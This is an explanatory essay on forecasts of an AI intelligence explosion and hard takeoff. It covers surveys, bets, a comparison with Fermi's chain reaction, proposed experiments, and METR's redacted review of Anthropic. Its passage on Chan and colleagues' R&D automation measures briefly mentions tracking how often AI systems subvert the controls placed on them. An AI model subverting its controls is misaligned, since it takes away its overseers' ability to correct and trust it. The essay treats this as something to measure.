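Naam also compared *AI 2027* with the evidence and found that real progress looked nothing like the scenario. Naam saw no runaway acceleration in the measurements available in September 2026, and argued that real AI research is harder than benchmarks and the forecasts based on them suggest. In November, Zvi thought the evidence put progress several months ahead of the scenario.

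The two writers differ partly because Naam wrote more than a month before METR's assessment and could not use its data on unreleased models. They also measured different things. The scenario can be behind schedule on what AI achieves in practice and ahead of schedule on how much AI speeds up work inside one laboratory. It was wrong, for example, about China merging its AI projects by mid-2026. The speed-up matters more for takeoff because the scenario's later events depend on it, but it is harder to measure than what AI achieves in practice.

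Mowshowitz did not adopt the new dates in full. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

### What AI researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) brought together about two dozen prominent researchers in 2009 to discuss the long-term future of AI. Their report described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity. The panel did not publish probabilities, so nobody can score its opinion as a forecast. The report is mainly evidence of how few leading researchers took the idea seriously at the time.

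In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. About 29 percent of those asked thought this argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, slightly more than half gave it at least an even chance.

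Another question from 2016, more directly about a hard takeoff, asked how soon machines would be vastly better than people at all professions once human-level AI existed. The median answer was a 10 percent chance within two years and 50 percent within thirty. Most respondents therefore leaned towards a soft takeoff but did not consider a hard one absurd.

Wording has a large effect on such answers. In 2023, the researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together. Given the 69-year gap, the researchers probably don't have precise beliefs for a survey to measure.

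In August 2025, METR (2025) published a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experienced AI forecasters and ten superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to match that.

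The median was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. Assuming that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects raised the superforecasters' median to 18 percent but hardly changed the experts'. Both groups thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would reveal little, because many of them already expected it.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts' medians were above 18 percent for each of four extreme events, which included world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. With only 18 participants, the study offers only tentative evidence of where people disagree. A threefold acceleration is also far short of a hard takeoff.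 METR's more recent estimate of a twofold speed-up covers only one company and uses a different measure.

*Introducing LEAP* (2025) presents the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a larger panel of AI experts. The experts estimated that 23 percent of the panel would later say that events by 2030 had most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The report first seemed to give this figure as the probability of rapid progress, but someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected its wording after critics, including titotal, pointed this out.

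For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to explain the reasons for their views and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

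Most of the interviewed researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had watched from inside the companies as earlier objections failed. They had also chosen to work there, often because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers benefit from optimism. The academics said their culture rewards criticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Because the sample was not random, the interviews are better evidence of why people hold each view than of how common each view is.

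### Predictions that have come due

Early believers in an intelligence explosion set dates that were too soon. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. That same year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Vinge predicted in a 1993 essay that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. The latest date he gave, 2030, has not yet passed.

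Sceptics have a poor record too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later. In 2014 Naam argued that very little work was being done on strong AI because no company had a reason to build it. Google bought DeepMind that year, and OpenAI started the year after. Naam mainly meant conscious machines with a will of their own, which companies still don't set out to build. But he expected AI to stay specialised because of this lack of interest, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on general-purpose systems.

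More recent doubts have become outdated even faster. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. Within months, Claude Opus 4.5, Codex 5.2 and then Claude Opus 4.6 had each exceeded the author's expectations, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, though AI research has not yet been fully automated.

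Organised forecasts show a similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, both groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

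Forecasters do not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey by AI Digest, about half of which concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Participants expected the best model to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the end of 2025, but it reached 81 percent. However, the AI companies earned about twice as much as participants expected.

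### From benchmarks to takeoff

Someone who has predicted benchmark scores well deserves more trust about next year's scores, but most of those predictions extended trends from a period when people did nearly all the research. A takeoff forecast covers the period after AI takes over the research, when the trend is supposed to change. The predictions in *AI 2027* that anyone has been able to grade are about the period before its intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo could be right about all of them and wrong about the nine months that follow, because those months depend on returns to research, experiments and generation times that the early predictions did not test.

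A wager between two experts shows how little one benchmark result can settle about takeoff. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expected a gradual takeoff, and Yudkowsky expected an abrupt one. They struggled to find anything before takeoff that they predicted differently. They eventually bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent.

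Yudkowsky's forecast was closer. Suppose an observer had considered the two views of takeoff equally likely, and had given the gold medal an 8 percent chance if Christiano's view was right and a 16 percent chance if Yudkowsky's was. After the medal, the observer should give Yudkowsky's view a probability of two-thirds. Even this overstates the evidence, because a person can expect fast progress in mathematics for reasons unrelated to takeoff. By November 2026, according to Zvi, Christiano was himself predicting very rapid progress very soon.

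## Whether the claim can be tested by scientific methods

Christiano and Yudkowsky found that a gradual takeoff and an abrupt one would look similar in advance. If they are right, belief in an abrupt takeoff may rest on little evidence. Several critics have called that belief faith or wishful thinking, though their objections differ.

### The charge of faith

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) accused believers in the Singularity of sloppy reasoning and wishful thinking. He objected most to their habit of assuming that past growth trends would continue. He argued that Moore's law had held for decades partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep up with it, so it gave no reason to expect the same growth in medicine or brain science.

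One of Nordmann's examples was communication between brains and computers, which had sped up from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts projected that it would match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending each bit took great concentration, and that removing this obstacle would require far more knowledge of how thoughts relate to events in the brain. The projection missed its date, but Nordmann overestimated the obstacle. In 2023 two American teams reported that paralysed people with brain implants had communicated at 62 and 78 words per minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The participants tried to speak, and neural networks trained on recordings turned the signals into words without any general theory of thought.

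Nordmann also doubted that technology was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had mattered much less. This is a reasonable argument against Kurzweil's smooth curve, but it hardly affects Good's argument. As one reader pointed out in a comment on the article, self-improving AI could start an acceleration even if technology had not been accelerating before.

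In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that people believe in the Singularity on faith, without relying on reason. They compared it to the miracles of Christianity because it would be very important, nobody has seen it and it is remote in time. A sound argument or good evidence could make belief in such an event rational, but they thought believers in an intelligence explosion had neither. They did not conclude that the explosion would never happen.

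This charge was fair to much of the case in 2012. Chalmers had set out a valid argument but supported its crucial premise with little more than the example of Turing. The charge is less fair now that researchers have tried to measure returns to research, uplift and the other quantities the conclusion depends on.

### What the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. A group of AI agents usually consists of many copies of one trained model. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone too near its own loudspeaker, whose sound feeds back until it breaks up into noise. Lasting improvement needs fresh variety and a reliable signal of what counts as better. Automatic checks supply that signal for code and mathematics, but he doubts they can supply it for choosing research questions. He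 cites the shadow evaluations, in which agents continued with approaches that had plainly failed.

Like Chollet's argument, this one works best against a program that improves itself in isolation. An AI company is a more open system, because its pretraining scores and speed tests do not depend on the model's self-evaluation. Copies of one model may well share blind spots. Researchers can check this by giving an open problem to a hundred copies, to a mixture of different models and to a hundred people, then counting the distinct approaches each group tries.

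Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not require AI systems to improve themselves unaided. A company with a constant number of staff and chips could meet it even if its AI systems could not manage a week of research alone, because the staff would be part of the feedback loop and only growth in their number would count as outside help.

### Judging an event that has never happened

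People can assess a claim that something unprecedented will happen by checking the claim's premises. In 1939 nobody had seen a nuclear chain reaction, but several laboratories found that a splitting uranium atom releases two or more neutrons on average. A chain reaction was therefore possible if not too many neutrons escaped or were absorbed. Fermi's team then built test piles too small to sustain a reaction and used them to calculate k, the number of new neutrons that each neutron would lead to in a pile of unlimited size. In 1941 k was about 0.87. By the summer of 1942, with purer materials, it was 1.007, and the first reactor ran that December.

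A hard takeoff should happen if AI can do nearly all of AI research, if the returns to that research are high enough, and if each generation is short enough. Each condition could be false. Someone who considers each one 70 percent likely, given those before it, should put the probability of all three at about 34 percent, which is high enough to take a hard takeoff seriously without assuming it will happen.

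The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies a loop strength of 0.56. Like Fermi's 0.87, this describes a process that cannot yet sustain itself. But Fermi's team knew how neutrons behave and could calculate what a larger or purer pile would do. Researchers have no comparable theory for calculating, from the loop's strength today, how strong it will be when models are far more capable.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) defends what Williams calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, does not confidently predict that progress is about to stop, and does not assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. This sceptic may still doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world. Like Thorstad, Williams thinks extraordinary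 claims require extraordinary evidence.

Williams adds that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive. At most they show that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and he thinks the believers are right about the direction. That supports a hard takeoff less than it seems to, because a hard takeoff differs from a soft one in speed and scale. His other conclusion, which matters more in practice, is that if the sceptics could be wrong, governments and companies have to account for that in their decisions.

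### Signs for and against

Several observations would make a self-sustaining loop more likely or less likely.

| What to watch | In favour of the loop | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency while computing power stays fixed | Its percentage growth rate rises | Its percentage growth rate falls |
| Generation time | It keeps shrinking without smaller gains per generation | It stops shrinking, and the gains stay the same or shrink |
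| Messy research problems without a score | AI improves on them about as fast as on scored problems | The gap persists or widens |
| Extra research effort from each ECI point | It rises above about 15 percent | It stays well below that |
| Spending on AI agents for research | Improvements continue as spending grows | They run out after the easy ones |

The first row would be the most direct evidence, but no leading company has stopped adding chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but that compute was still growing, so the finding does not show that progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. A company could test this on a small scale by giving one team a fixed set of chips for a year and measuring whether its later gains came faster than its early ones.

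The 15 percent in the table comes from the calibration, which sets returns to research at 1. If returns were 0.5, each point would have to add about 30 percent. A stable generation time rules out a singularity but not a hard takeoff.

### What a sudden threshold would hide

Some of these signs would be useless if takeoff starts only when AI takes over people's last tasks. While people still do a tenth of the original work at their old pace, research can go at most ten times as fast. That limit disappears once AI does all the work, although experiments and chips may impose others.

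If people still do a tenth of the work, AI might learn to do that tenth next year, with a hard takeoff following, or it might take thirty years. Until the takeoff begins, the overall speed of research, benchmark scores, revenue and national output could be identical in both cases, so these figures would not help an observer tell them apart. Neither a modest speed-up nor the absence of an explosion would therefore show whether the hard-takeoff claim is true.

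The tasks still done by people would be more informative. If people's share of the work fell from 40 percent to 20 and then 10 in successive years, full automation would probably come sooner than if it fell from 40 to 35 and then 33. Even this trend could mislead if the last few tasks are the hardest, so an observer would also need to know which tasks remain.

Researchers can also run small self-improvement loops without people, much as Fermi built piles too small to sustain a reaction. METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which AI agents soon ran out of improvements, was close to this. The result is evidence against a strong loop at that scale with those agents. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether newer agents keep finding improvements for longer.

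Anyone who predicts a sudden threshold should also say where it is. If believers can explain every year without a takeoff by saying that AI was not good enough yet, critics can fairly call the claim a matter of faith. A testable version might be that, once an AI company gains nothing from its human researchers, the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency will halve within a year. If it had not halved two years after that point, that version would be false.

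### Experiments on labour and computing power

AI companies have expanded their staff and computing power together, which makes it hard to tell from past records how much each contributed. Ho and Whitfill therefore called for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial that would give some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power.

The size of the increase matters a great deal. The table shows how much faster research would go with extra labour and the same computing power, assuming the two start with equal weight.

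| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 times | 5.5 times |

Doubling the labour barely distinguishes the three cases, because ordinary differences between teams could easily exceed the gap between 1.3 and 1.5. A tenfold increase would separate them clearly, but no company can give many of its teams ten times as many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to save money. This would also make tenfold increases practical, although the result would apply only to work that AI agents can do.

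Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers what they would expect from doubling either input or both. Judging by the table, the answers would have to be accurate to within a few percent. That accuracy would be hard to achieve, given how badly the developers in METR's 2025 trial judged their own speed.

Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomized trial of how much extra capability helps researchers. A company could give some teams a newer model and the rest an older one. If the models were one ECI point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 15 percent gain in research from the 9 percent in the rough calibration. With a four-point gap, the gains would be about 75 and 41 percent, which are much easier to tell apart. The company would have to stop the teams from sharing discoveries during the trial, or the difference would shrink. It would also have to keep some researchers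 on an inferior model for months, which its managers might well refuse.

### Figures that companies could release

Other questions need no experiment, because the companies already have the data or could collect it. Cunningham and colleagues consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024 and separate staff numbers for researchers and engineers.

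Knowing what share of spending goes on running AI for research would be especially useful, because it could settle much of the disagreement between Naam's estimate of the loop and the higher one.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures because they think benchmarks are not enough. Most benchmarks test software engineering but not the choice of research ideas, and it is unclear to what extent higher scores lead to faster research. The measures include how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Others cover human oversight, such as how often AI systems subvert the controls on them.

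No single measure would be enough to show that AI was replacing researchers. If a company spent a growing share of its research budget on equipment, for example, it might just be buying more chips. Replacement would be the more likely explanation if the number of researchers was also falling and those who remained spent most of their time checking AI's work.

Companies may not want competitors to see such figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets but could hide a takeoff that began at one company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the industry average would rise by only 20 percent.

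### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how difficult disclosure is in practice. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. The redactions cover most of the key evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. That analysis bears directly on whether the acceleration can continue.

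Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement published by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would damage the company commercially and might give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR.

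The safety argument is reasonable. If particular methods are speeding up research at Anthropic, publishing them could speed it up elsewhere. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's business, and the company was about to sell shares to the public, so outsiders have good reason to want the evidence. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so other experts might have read it differently.

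Company summaries are a poor substitute for the underlying evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

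An unrelated case shows why access to data matters. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a large American company that had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, team by team in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. The paper looked like some of the best evidence so far that AI speeds up real research, and two leading MIT economists praised it.

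In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the work to the two economists, who could not resolve them and went to the university. In May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It did not say publicly what was wrong, citing student privacy. Expert readers had believed the results for months, because a reader can check a paper's reasoning without being able to tell whether its data are real.

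Nothing suggests a similar problem with METR's assessment, since its staff saw Anthropic's internal records themselves. But nobody outside the two organisations can repeat the analysis. Anthropic could let a second evaluator repeat it under the same confidentiality terms, without publishing anything more. If that evaluator worked separately and reached a similar estimate, outsiders would have better reason to trust the result, although both evaluators would still depend on records that Anthropic supplied.
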